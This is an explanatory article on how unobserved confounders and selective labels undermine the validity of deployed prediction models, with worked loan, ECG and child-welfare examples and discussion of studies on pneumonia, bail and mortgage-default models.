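# Unobserved confounders in deployed prediction systems: what can and cannot be established about a model's validity

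## Hidden variables and what it means for a prediction to be valid

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use statistical models to estimate how likely events are, such as an applicant defaulting on a loan or a defendant missing a court date. Developers usually train such a model on records of past cases and test it on other records from the same files. Earlier human decisions shaped those files. For example, a loan officer approved only some applicants, and only those applicants had the chance to repay. If the officer acted on a fact that was missing from the file and also affected repayment, the file gives a distorted picture of risk. Statisticians call the missing fact an unobserved confounder.

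The difficulty nearly always arises when developers want a model to improve on human judgement. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use one type of such system, risk assessment tools, when deciding on release before trial.

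In homelessness services, for example, many housing authorities score applicants with a standard vulnerability survey, the VI-SPDAT, and researchers now train models on the survey answers and on what later happened to each person. But the caseworkers who allocated the housing knew things the survey didn't record. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions a person's social connections, their apparent resilience, and unlogged details from conversation. Suppose caseworkers gave housing to the people who seemed worst off in these ways. The records of what happens to people without housing would then exclude them, so everyone with similar survey answers would look safer than they are. A model trained on these records would rank too low the people whose unrecorded troubles had led caseworkers to prioritize them.

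### A loan example

Lending provides a simple example of the problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for the same loan, and their applications match in every recorded respect, from last year's income to credit history. Of these people, 280 have recently lost a job, but the form has no field for that. Loan officers learn of it in conversation and do not write it down.

An applicant who has lost a job has a 55% chance of defaulting if the bank lends to them. For other applicants, the chance is 5%. The officers act on what they hear, approving 70 of the 280 applicants who have lost a job and 630 of the other 720. Within each group, their choices are unrelated to the risk of default, and everyone they approve takes the loan.

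| | Applicants | Approved | Default risk if approved | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently lost a job | 280 | 70 | 55% | 38.5 |
| Did not | 720 | 630 | 5% | 31.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | | 70 |

The bank sees only the bottom row. It has 700 loans with 70 defaults, a 10% default rate, and no repayment history for the 300 people it refused. Its files contain nothing that distinguishes the 280 applicants from the other 720.

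### Covariates, decisions and potential outcomes

Covariates, X, are the recorded facts about a person or case that a model can use. In the example, X is the information on the application form. The decision, D, is the past human choice, with D = 1 for an approved loan and D = 0 for a refusal. A hidden variable, U, is anything that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the records the model is based on. In the example, U is job loss.

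The outcome may depend on the decision, so the standard approach gives each applicant two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen if the bank granted the loan, and Y(0) is what would happen if it refused. Both are defined whatever the bank decides, but at most one is ever observed. The bank has little interest in Y(0), since nobody defaults on a loan they never received. It wants to know P(Y(1) = 1 | X), the probability of default, given this application, if it lends. A housing agency instead wants to know Y(0), whether someone would return to homelessness without help, and it can observe this only for people it did not house. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the bank's task "selective opportunity" and the agency's "selective intervention".

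Data have selective labels when outcomes exist only for the cases that past decision-makers selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm with judges, since they could observe new crimes only among released defendants. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) write the recorded outcome as D times the true outcome, where D is 1 if the loan was made and 0 if it was not. A zero in the default column can therefore mean that the borrower repaid or that no loan was made. They also point out that real loan records reflect both the bank's offer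 and the applicant's acceptance, so an applicant's private reasons for declining can also affect the data without being recorded. The example omits the applicant's choice.

Missing outcomes would be a minor problem if the officers had chosen at random among people with the same form, because the approved applicants could then stand in for the refused ones. The assumption that past decisions were as good as random within each group of identical covariates is called unconfoundedness. Formally, Y(d) is independent of D given X, for d = 0 and d = 1. A randomised trial satisfies it by design. Outside trials it fails easily, and Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who takes a person's demeanour into account. Two further assumptions usually accompany it. Every kind of applicant must have had some chance of either decision, and the decision about one person must not change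 the outcome for another. The loan example satisfies both and violates only unconfoundedness. Officers approved 25% of the people who had lost a job and 87.5% of the rest, and those who had lost a job were eleven times as likely to default.

If one could add job loss to the covariates, the fault would disappear. Edmonds and colleagues observe that some version of this is always true, because U can stand for whatever is missing, so decisions and potential outcomes are independent given X and U together. This is always safe to assume, but it doesn't directly help because nobody has data on U.

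Epidemiologists traditionally used "confounder" for any variable that came before the exposure (here, the decision) and was associated with both the exposure and the outcome. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) shows that this is too loose, because adjusting for some variables that fit the description creates bias where there was none. This can happen when a variable is the joint product of two unrelated causes, one that affects the decision and another that affects the outcome. The paper instead defines a confounder as a member of some set of variables that makes the decision independent of the potential outcomes, where no smaller selection from that set would do so. Among applicants with identical forms, job loss meets this definition by itself, because approval is related to default risk until job loss is taken into account. An unobserved confounder is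 a hidden variable that influenced both a past decision and the outcome.

### Identification and estimation

With 700 loans, chance alone could move the observed default rate by a percentage point or so in either direction. This is an estimation problem, which more data will solve. With seven million loans made in the same way, the bank would know the default rate among people these officers approved to within a few hundredths of a point, but it would know no more than before about the people they refused. That gap is an identification problem. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value.

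The term comes from economics. Koopmans illustrated it in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) with a market where an observer sees only the price and the quantity sold in each period. Each observed point is where a demand line and a supply line cross, and both lines shift for reasons the observer cannot see. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. Every price and quantity that fits the true equations also fits the false one, so no number of observations can reveal that it is false. The prankster could replace the supply equation in the same way.

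Suppose rainfall affects supply but does not appear in the demand equation. The demand equation is then identified, because any mixture of the two equations would include rainfall and so could not be mistaken for demand. The supply equation is still not identified. Identifying demand required both a new variable and an assumption about which equation it belongs in, and if that assumption is false, the result no longer holds.

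Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, states the general rule that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. Stronger assumptions or data of a different kind can. Data combined with a weaker assumption can also limit a quantity to a range, called its bounds. Standard machine learning practices address estimation almost exclusively. Larger training sets, held-out test data and cross-validation all guard against mistaking noise in a sample for signal, but none of them addresses the bank's problem, because the same officers handled the held-out loans.

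### What a valid prediction is

The term "validity" comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether, for example, an intelligence test measures intelligence. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) apply it to prediction in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They call a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts the quantity we think it does. Validity is therefore a relation between a model and a claim about what it predicts, so the same model can be valid under one claim and invalid under another.

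Construct validity is the degree to which a measure matches the concept behind it, such as how well arrest records match actual offending. Internal validity is the degree to which a study's claims hold in the study's own setting. For predictive models, it can mean more specifically that there is a defensible causal relationship between the model's inputs and its target. External validity is the degree to which the claims hold for other people, places and times.

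The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in hospitals, shows how external validity can fail. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

A hidden confounder can threaten more than one of these kinds of validity. A model trained on the bank's 700 loans learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the default rate among people with this application whom the officers approved. For that group, the 10% forecast is correct, and a test on held-out loans will confirm it. The problem arises when the bank treats 10% as the risk for everyone who submits this application and lends accordingly. Coston and colleagues would call this population misalignment, a threat to external validity, because the approved applicants do not represent all applicants. They describe earlier work on consumer lending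 in which gaps in a model's performance between demographic groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Where the decision also changes the outcome, as a housing placement does, they would call it target misalignment as well, a threat to construct validity. Classifying the problem matters less than stating which people and which decision the forecast is about.

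### Poor labels and hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is easily confused with a badly chosen label. Courts cannot observe every crime, so developers of pretrial tools use re-arrest as a proxy for new crimes, but police do not arrest all offenders at the same rate. Developers of a widely used US healthcare tool predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced more barriers to care. The tool looked fair when judged by cost, but researchers found large racial disparities when they checked it against more direct measures of health.

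Confounding and measurement error are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. If the court released every defendant, every outcome would be on record, and the judges' private impressions could no longer distort who is in the data. That would remove the confounding, but re-arrest would still be a poor measure of crime. If the judges instead decided as before and the court had a perfect record of every offence, the label would be accurate. But the defendants in jail would still have no outcome under release, and whatever the judges saw in them would still be missing from the file. Guerdan and colleagues similarly treat measurement error and confounding as separate ways a label can mislead.

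Real systems often have both faults, and fixing one can make people overconfident about the other. In the loan example, the label is not part of the problem, because default is close to what a lender cares about.

### When a hidden variable does no harm

Every prediction omits some variables, and most of these omissions do not harm its validity. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. One person is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another is deciding whether to take an umbrella and needs only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. A forecast for an umbrella problem needs low error, but its coefficients do not need any causal meaning.

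Their worked example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare. The surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so patients benefit only if they live long enough afterward. They used insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after the operation, as 4.2% did. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, which would make the outcome depend on the decision to operate. Claims data surely miss much about a patient's frailty, but for patients like those surgeons already operate on, this makes the predictions less precise, not wrong.

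The loan example shows how much accuracy a model can lose when a variable is missing. If the bank had lent to all 1,000 applicants, it would have expected 154 defaults among those who had lost a job and 36 among the others, or 19% overall, compared with the 10% now in its files. A model that forecast 19% for this application would be correct on average for the people who submit it, although none of them has a 19% risk. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for default, 0 for repayment), would be about 0.154. A model with access to job loss could forecast 55% for applicants who had lost a job and 5% for the others, which would reduce the error to about 0.104. The missing variable therefore adds about 0.05 to the error. This loss of accuracy would affect individual applicants, but P(Y | X) would still be a correct target.

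Hidden variables can sometimes make predictions much less accurate. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families in depth to find out why forecasts of how people's lives will go can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in AI. An inaccurate forecast can still mean what its users take it to mean.

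This result holds only under certain conditions, and the main one concerns whether the decision affects the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues divide prediction tasks on this basis. In a decision-independent task, such as estimating the nutritional content of a meal or counting the objects in a picture, the answer is the same whatever anyone decides. Hidden variables cannot confound such a task, and they may even help, because a person who sees them can add information the model lacks. In a decision-dependent task, such as those involving loans, bail, medical treatment or child protection, the decision affects the outcome. Most consequential uses of prediction are of this type, but laboratory experiments on how people work with AI advice often use decision-independent tasks. Good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence about courts and banks.

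The outcome must be observed as well as independent of the decision. In one case that Rambachan and colleagues consider, a doctor decides whether to test a patient for a heart attack. The test does not change whether the patient is having one, but the hospital records a diagnosis only for patients it tests, so the recorded label depends on the decision. If doctors choose whom to test partly by how ill someone looks, which no one enters in the chart, estimates based on tested patients will overstate the risk for untested patients with the same chart.

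A decision can also change the outcome when no labels are missing. Child welfare agencies know whether each child reported to them is later reported again. But as Coston and colleagues point out, an investigation may bring the family help, and the help may prevent the second report. P(Y | X) in the agency's records then averages over families who got help and families who did not, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to a family without help. If call screeners chose whom to investigate by the tone of a phone call, adjusting for the recorded facts will not fix that. The average also shifts whenever the agency changes its practice. Even in an umbrella problem, conditions have to stay stable. If job losses became more common among people with this same application, the 19% figure would be out of date however the bank had collected its data.

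A hidden variable confounds past lending only if it is linked to both the decision and the outcome. Job loss is linked to both. If the officers had never asked about work, people who had lost a job would have made up about 28% of the approved group, the same share as among applicants, and the 700 loans would have defaulted at about 19%. An officer's good mood on a Friday may get more people approved, but it is unrelated to whether they repay, so it does not distort the default rate.

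## How past decisions based on unrecorded information distort the labels

Hidden variables can distort the labels when outcomes are missing for people who were refused loans or bail, or when help changed the outcomes, as in child welfare. In each situation, a short calculation gives the size of the error.

### Outcomes missing for refused cases

For people with the same covariates, overall risk is an average of the risk among those selected (here, approved) and the risk among those refused, weighted by the size of each group:

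P(Y(1) = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y(1) = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y(1) = 1 | X, D = 0)

The bank's records supply every term except the last, the risk among people it refused. The two shares add up to 1, so subtracting the risk among the selected from both sides gives:

true risk − risk among the selected = share refused × (risk among the refused − risk among the selected)

In the loan example, the officers refused 300 people, of whom 210 had lost a job and 90 had not. If the bank had lent to them anyway, it would have expected 115.5 defaults from the 210 and 4.5 from the 90. That is 120 defaults in total, a rate of 40%, compared with 10% among the people it approved. The error is the share of applicants refused (0.3) times the difference between the two default rates (0.3), or 0.09. The true risk is therefore 19%, compared with 10% in the data.

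The bank knows what share of applicants it refused, but not how much their risk differs from that of approved applicants with the same recorded information. A developer who trains a model on approved loans and applies it to every applicant assumes there is no difference.

Better human judgement can make the labels worse. Suppose the officers had refused all 280 people who had lost a job and approved the other 720. The bank would have had fewer defaults, but the default rate in its files would be 5%, and the error would grow to 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.

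The error can also differ between groups, which affects how a model ranks people. Suppose that on a second type of application, the officers refuse only 5% of people, 12% of the approved applicants default, and 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. A model trained on approved loans would rate these applicants as riskier than those in the original example (12% against 10%), although the true risk across all applicants, including those refused, is lower (12.4% against 19%).

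In bail decisions, the direction of the error depends on how well judges can tell who will flee. If a judge jails defendants who are more likely to flee for reasons missing from the file, the records of released defendants will understate the risk for defendants in general. If the judge instead jails people who seem nervous but would have returned to court, the records will overstate that risk.

### Medical tests

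With medical tests, the labelled cases are usually the riskier ones. Medical statisticians have long studied a version of this problem called verification bias, which arises when researchers measure a diagnostic method's accuracy using only patients who later had a definitive test.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how doctors' testing decisions can mislead a model that uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Doctors choose whom to test partly by the ECG and partly by information the model does not have. If a patient's ECG looks normal, the doctor will probably order a test only if something else is worrying. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore ill more often than untested patients with normal ECGs, and the model can learn to associate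 a normal ECG with high risk.

The distortion can be large. Suppose doctors test every patient with an abnormal ECG but only one in ten with a normal ECG.

| ECG | Share tested | Ill, among tested | Ill, among untested | Ill, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100% | 10% | none untested | 10% |
| Normal | 10% | 25% | 1% | 3.4% |

A model trained on the tested patients would predict that patients with a normal ECG have two and a half times the risk of those with an abnormal one, when they actually have about a third of the risk. This matches the error formula, which gives the difference between the true risk for normal ECGs and the risk among those tested as 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.25), or about −22 percentage points.

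### Outcomes changed by help

When every case has an outcome but help lowered some people's risk, the recorded rate, P(Y = 1 | X), differs from the risk without help, P(Y(0) = 1 | X). For the people who did not get help, the recorded outcome is already Y(0), so the whole error comes from the people who did:

risk without help − recorded rate = share helped × (risk the helped would have faced without help − their risk with help)

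This is called an intervention effect. It can arise even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew, and it is largest where help was common and worked well. A model trained on such records will give low scores to the kinds of people the agency has helped most successfully.

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s University of Pittsburgh project that aimed to reduce costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died in hospital. The models looked accurate. Seven of them each selected the tenth of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 435 people, and no more than about two patients in each group died.

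In the same project, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues built models from if-then rules (*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, 1995). One set of rules classified 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, a death rate that met the doctors' target of about 1%.

But every patient in the data had been in hospital, so both papers had to assume, as they state, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. In the formula, the share helped was 100%, so the error for each type of patient was the full benefit of hospital care. Cooper and colleagues noted that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, but that this would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead randomising which doctors could use the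 model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a rule-based system that learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in combination with pneumonia that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. A model that recommended home treatment on this basis would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

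The model lacked information about the treatment. Asthma was in the records, so it was not a hidden variable. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek care faster. Arriving early might help patients even outside intensive care, so it is unclear how much of the lower death rate came from intensive care. The doctors credited intensive care when the team showed them the rule, but they said only that this explanation was probably right.

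The project's most accurate models were neural networks, one of which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team still decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not inspect the networks for similar problems that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, which would have made their risk look lower than it was. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see its weight on asthma and change it.

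Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on the same patients, and it again rated asthma as protective. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspected the same cause. Reading a model helps only when a pattern looks wrong to an expert. If good care had only reduced a large risk to a moderate one, the model would have shown a moderate risk, and nobody would have had reason to question it.

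### Child welfare screening

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied intervention effects in over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners decide whether to investigate a family (D = 1) or not (D = 0). The outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the agency would place a child outside the home, but the agency records that outcome only for families it investigates.

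The researchers trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that screeners had not investigated. The first estimates risk under the agency's past practice, while the second estimates Y(0), the risk if the agency does nothing, which is what a screener needs to know.

Comparing the models' predictions with recorded outcomes is misleading, because a correct prediction that a family will have trouble if not investigated counts as an error whenever an investigation prevents the trouble. The all-calls model scored better on this comparison. On the uninvestigated calls alone, the two models performed about equally. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if no family had been investigated, by giving more weight to uninvestigated families that resembled investigated ones. Against this estimate, the no-investigation model was better, and the all-calls model underestimated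 risk.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated families if the agency had left them alone, so the researchers looked for other checks. They reasoned that if social workers are good at judging risk, children they later placed outside the home should have had high scores. But the all-calls model rated more cases as high-risk among the families that screeners had not investigated than among those that were investigated, offered services or had a child placed. If the agency investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, roughly its current rate, the all-calls model would miss nearly 50% of the cases that ended in placement, and the no-investigation model would miss 27%. As a predictor of placement, the all-calls model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The no-investigation model had an AUC of 0.62, which is better but still weak.

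These checks depend on trusting the social workers, so the researchers also ran a simulation of 100,000 cases in which they knew each case's outcome both with and without help. Help reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 40% to the recorded 17%. The model trained on all the cases again scored better on the standard test, although the other model was better at predicting risk without help.

Intervention effects can also make a fair model look unfair. Judged by recorded outcomes, the no-investigation model seemed poorly calibrated by race, meaning that its scores did not match outcome rates equally well for Black and white families. Coston and colleagues attribute this to Black families being more likely to receive an intervention that reduced their risk. When they instead compared the scores with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation, the model was well calibrated for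 both groups.

All of this assumes unconfoundedness, which the researchers say nobody can test. They consider the assumption reasonable because the records capture most of what screeners use, including workers' own ratings of risk and danger. If screeners also acted on something unrecorded, training on uninvestigated families would cause the same problem as in the loan example. The families left without help would be safer than their records suggest, as in the housing example from Edmonds and colleagues.

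The two errors can be hard to see when they occur together. In a hypothetical group of families with identical records, screeners investigate the half who sound most distressed on the phone. Without an investigation, 40% of these families would be reported again, but the investigation reduces this to 20%. Of the other half, 20% are reported again. The recorded rate is 20% in both halves, so both models would predict 20%, and the investigations would seem to have had no effect. The true risk without an investigation is 30% for the whole group.

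### Runtime confounding

Sometimes developers have a record of the confounder but cannot give it to the model when it is in use. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, call this runtime confounding. A hotline may record its calls but have no software that can analyse speech while the screener is deciding. The law or ethical concerns may rule out an input such as race, even if it influenced past decisions. Organisations may also want a simple model. A university, for instance, might leave out notes from meetings between students and advisers because a model that reads text is hard to interpret.

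Developers commonly respond by dropping the variable from the training data as well. The model then has the same error as if nobody had ever recorded the variable. The paper calculates this error by comparing how common the missing characteristic is among selected cases and among all cases. In the loan example, people who had lost a job make up 28% of applicants but only 10% of approved applicants. Job loss raises the risk of default by 50 percentage points, so the error is 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9 points, as before. Guessing the missing fact from the remaining covariates does not remove the error.

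But if developers have the variable in their training data, they can correct the error in two steps. Suppose the bank had recorded job loss but could not use it to score new applicants. The developers would first use the approved loans to estimate default risk from the application and job loss together, getting 55% for people who had lost a job and 5% for the rest. They would then apply these estimates to all 1,000 applicants, including those refused, and train the final model to predict the estimates from the application alone. The estimates average 0.28 × 55% + 0.72 × 5% = 19%, which is correct.

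This works only as well as the estimates from the first step. Coston and colleagues therefore prefer a "doubly robust" version, which also estimates how likely each person was to be approved. Let Z be the variable that is available only in development, m(X, Z) the estimated default risk, and π(X, Z) the estimated chance of approval. The final model is trained to predict

m(X, Z) + [D / π(X, Z)] × (Y − m(X, Z))

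For refused applicants, D = 0, so only the estimate m remains. For approved applicants, the formula adds the estimate's error, scaled up if similar applicants were rarely approved.

Suppose the first step wrongly estimated a 10% risk for everyone. The 70 approved applicants who had lost a job would have 31.5 more defaults than predicted, which becomes 126 more after dividing by their 25% chance of approval. The 630 other approved applicants would have 31.5 fewer defaults than predicted, which becomes 36 fewer after dividing by their 87.5% chance of approval. The net correction is 90 defaults per 1,000 applicants, which raises the estimate from 10% to 19%. If the default estimates were right and the approval estimates wrong, the corrections would average out to zero and the answer would again be 19%. More generally, the error from this stage depends on the product of the errors in the two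 estimates, so it can be small even if neither is very accurate.

*Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true outcome a stated share of the time. It also allows the model to be used on a population other than the one that supplied the training data, such as patients at a hospital that cannot collect all the same measurements.

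In simulations, the intervals were meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Intervals that ignored the runtime confounders missed this target at every sample size, and missed it by more as the number of confounders increased from 5 to 15. These intervals contained the outcome too often or not often enough, depending on how the method measured prediction errors, so a developer could not fix the problem just by widening every interval slightly. The corrected intervals contained the outcome close to 90% of the time.

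Both methods require the full training data to contain every confounder. Barnatchez and colleagues state that their assumptions are untestable and that an unmeasured confounder could make the intervals fail. Their method also assumes that people with the same available covariates have the same distribution of potential outcomes in both populations.

### Unrecorded information in bail hearings

Direct evidence of what decision-makers knew beyond the data is rare. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) found some in Harris County, Texas, where magistrates write down their reasons for bail decisions. They studied 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, decided by 21 magistrates. After each hearing, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which required no payment in advance, or set a secured bond, which the defendant had to pay to be released.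 The magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases.

For each magistrate, the researchers computed the full set of simple decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the recorded facts) that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as possible. They called a case unexplainable if all of these trees mispredicted the decision. About 18% of cases were unexplainable, and the share for individual magistrates ranged from 2% to 33%.

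The researchers then read the forms for 100 of these cases and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with boxes ticked for both types of bond. Others involved events outside the county. In one case, the county's data showed that the defendant had missed a court date, but not that he was in custody elsewhere at the time. The magistrate accepted this explanation and granted a personal bond.

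In the remaining cases, the magistrate relied on details that the data did not capture, such as the severity of an assault. For example, two defendants faced the same class of family assault charge. The magistrate granted a personal bond to one, who had sent threatening messages and slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, but refused it to the other, who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child.

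These forms show that unrecorded facts influenced decisions. To be confounders, the same facts must also affect what defendants do after release, and the study had no data on that. They plausibly do. For example, someone who missed court because he was in jail elsewhere may be more likely to appear next time than someone who chose to stay away. The clerical errors are a separate problem, because they make the record of the decision itself wrong.

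The 18% figure also does not measure how often magistrates used unrecorded information. If a severe assault and a long criminal record both pointed towards a secured bond, the trees would predict the decision correctly and the case would count as explained. But a written reason will usually contain some detail missing from a database, so finding such a detail in all 100 cases is less striking than it sounds. Reading a similar sample of explained cases would show how often they contain such details.

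The researchers removed the unexplainable cases before fitting their final model of each magistrate, which suited their aim of finding the rules that magistrates usually follow. A small decision tree then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates, although removing the cases that such trees got wrong made a good match more likely. A developer building a risk model should be wary of cleaning data this way, because it discards the cases where hidden information most clearly changed the decision.

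The forms could instead be used to reduce the confounding. If a county used the written reasons to code the severity of each assault and whether the defendant was in custody elsewhere, developers could use those facts in training, even if they were unavailable to a model before a hearing. Part of the hidden confounding would then become runtime confounding, which the two-step method can correct. Confounding from anything that influenced a magistrate but was not recorded on the form would remain.

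## How hidden variables undermine a model after it is deployed

A model trained on the results of past decisions can pass every test as long as people keep making decisions the same way. Deployment often changes how they decide. It can remove the people whose unrecorded knowledge kept the observed risk low, and it can alter the outcomes that developers later use to check the model. Hidden variables can also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to the model.

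### Replacing people who knew more

Suppose the bank in the loan example dismisses its loan officers and lends to anyone with a predicted default risk below 15%. The model, trained on the 700 approved loans, predicts 10% for all 1,000 applicants. The bank therefore lends to everyone and expects 100 defaults, but it gets 190. If the officers had stayed and kept choosing as before, the forecast would have remained correct for the people they approved.

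A change in lenders' incentives, rather than an algorithm, caused a similar problem on a large scale in the US market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. After 2000, lenders sold a growing share of these mortgages to investors, a practice known as securitisation. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) distinguishes "hard" information, such as a credit score, from "soft" information that an outsider cannot verify, such as the chance that a borrower will soon lose their job. Investors could price loans only on the hard information, so a lender who planned to sell a loan had little reason to pay an officer to collect the soft information.

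Interest rates moved as this explanation predicts. In 1997, a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in rates on new loans. By 2006, they explained almost 50%.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the average forecast was 7.8 percentage points too low. Falling house prices cannot explain this, because a national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

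The forecasts for loans made in 2006 were 25.5 points too low, partly because of house prices. Refitting the model on all loans made up to 2005 reduced the gap to 15.1 points. Adding the later changes in house prices as an input reduced it further, to 6.1 points.

Two other comparisons support the explanation. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for loans with little paperwork on the borrower's job and income, where soft information matters most. And when the researchers used low-paperwork loans from the late 1990s to predict defaults on similar loans made in 1999 and 2000, before the change, the average error was close to zero. The range of interest rates charged to people with the same credit score narrowed over time. It would have widened if cheaper funding had instead led lenders to accept riskier borrowers knowingly. All of this evidence is indirect, since the data contain no soft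 information.

### When the hidden variable becomes more common

A model can also go wrong when its original labels were complete. Suppose the bank had once lent to all 1,000 applicants and had a model that correctly predicted 19%. That figure is an average over the values of the hidden variable:

P(Y(1) = 1 | X) = Σᵤ P(Y(1) = 1 | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X)

The first term is the risk for people with a given value of U, and the second is how common that value is among people with the same application. If a recession doubles the share who have lost a job from 28% to 56%, the risk becomes 0.56 × 55% + 0.44 × 5% = 33%. The risk is still 55% for people who have lost a job and 5% for everyone else, but the model still predicts 19% overall because the applications look the same as before. This can happen with any hidden variable that affects the outcome, even if it is not a confounder.

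Covariate shift occurs when the mix of applications changes but the risk for each type of application does not. A bank can detect this shift at once by comparing new applications with old ones, and can adjust by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. The bank can detect a change in the risk itself, P(Y | X), only when loans start to fail.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) trained models on US mortgages from one year and tested them on mortgages from another. A model trained on home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults among loans from 2007, although the average credit score was about 705 in both years. The actual default rate rose from 8.6% for the 2006 loans to 11.8% for the 2007 loans. A 37% shortfall means that the model predicted about 7.4% for 2007. Changes in the recorded covariates would therefore have lowered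 the default rate slightly, and the whole increase came from higher risk among borrowers with the same recorded covariates.

Much of the information the model lacked was about events that happened after people applied. In the two years after the loan, the local unemployment rate rose by an average of 27% for the 2006 borrowers and 106% for the 2007 borrowers. When Kiefer and Mayock gave the model data on how local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates later changed, which no lender could have known in advance, the shortfall fell from 37% to 12%.

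Their explanation has the same structure as the formula above. People default after some event, such as losing their income or coming to owe more than their home is worth. The link between that event and default may be stable, but the event's link to the application changes with the economy. Buyers who made no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than similar buyers who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value in the 2007 data, and 0.9 points more likely in the 2016 data. Random forests, a more flexible machine learning method, usually did worse than logistic regression.

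Kiefer and Mayock find the securitisation explanation unsatisfying because the models kept failing after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. The later failures show that default models can fail without it, but not that it was harmless in 2004. Default records alone could not settle the matter, because the bank would see the same rise in defaults whether its officers stopped asking about work or layoffs increased. In either case, more of its borrowers would have lost a job.

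### Image models that recognise the hospital

In medical imaging, a hidden variable can leave traces in the data. For example, a hospital with sicker patients may also use a particular scanner. A model can detect that scanner's traces in an image and treat them as signs of disease, even if it isn't given the image's source. This is a form of shortcut learning, and it fails in places where the same traces have a different relationship to disease.

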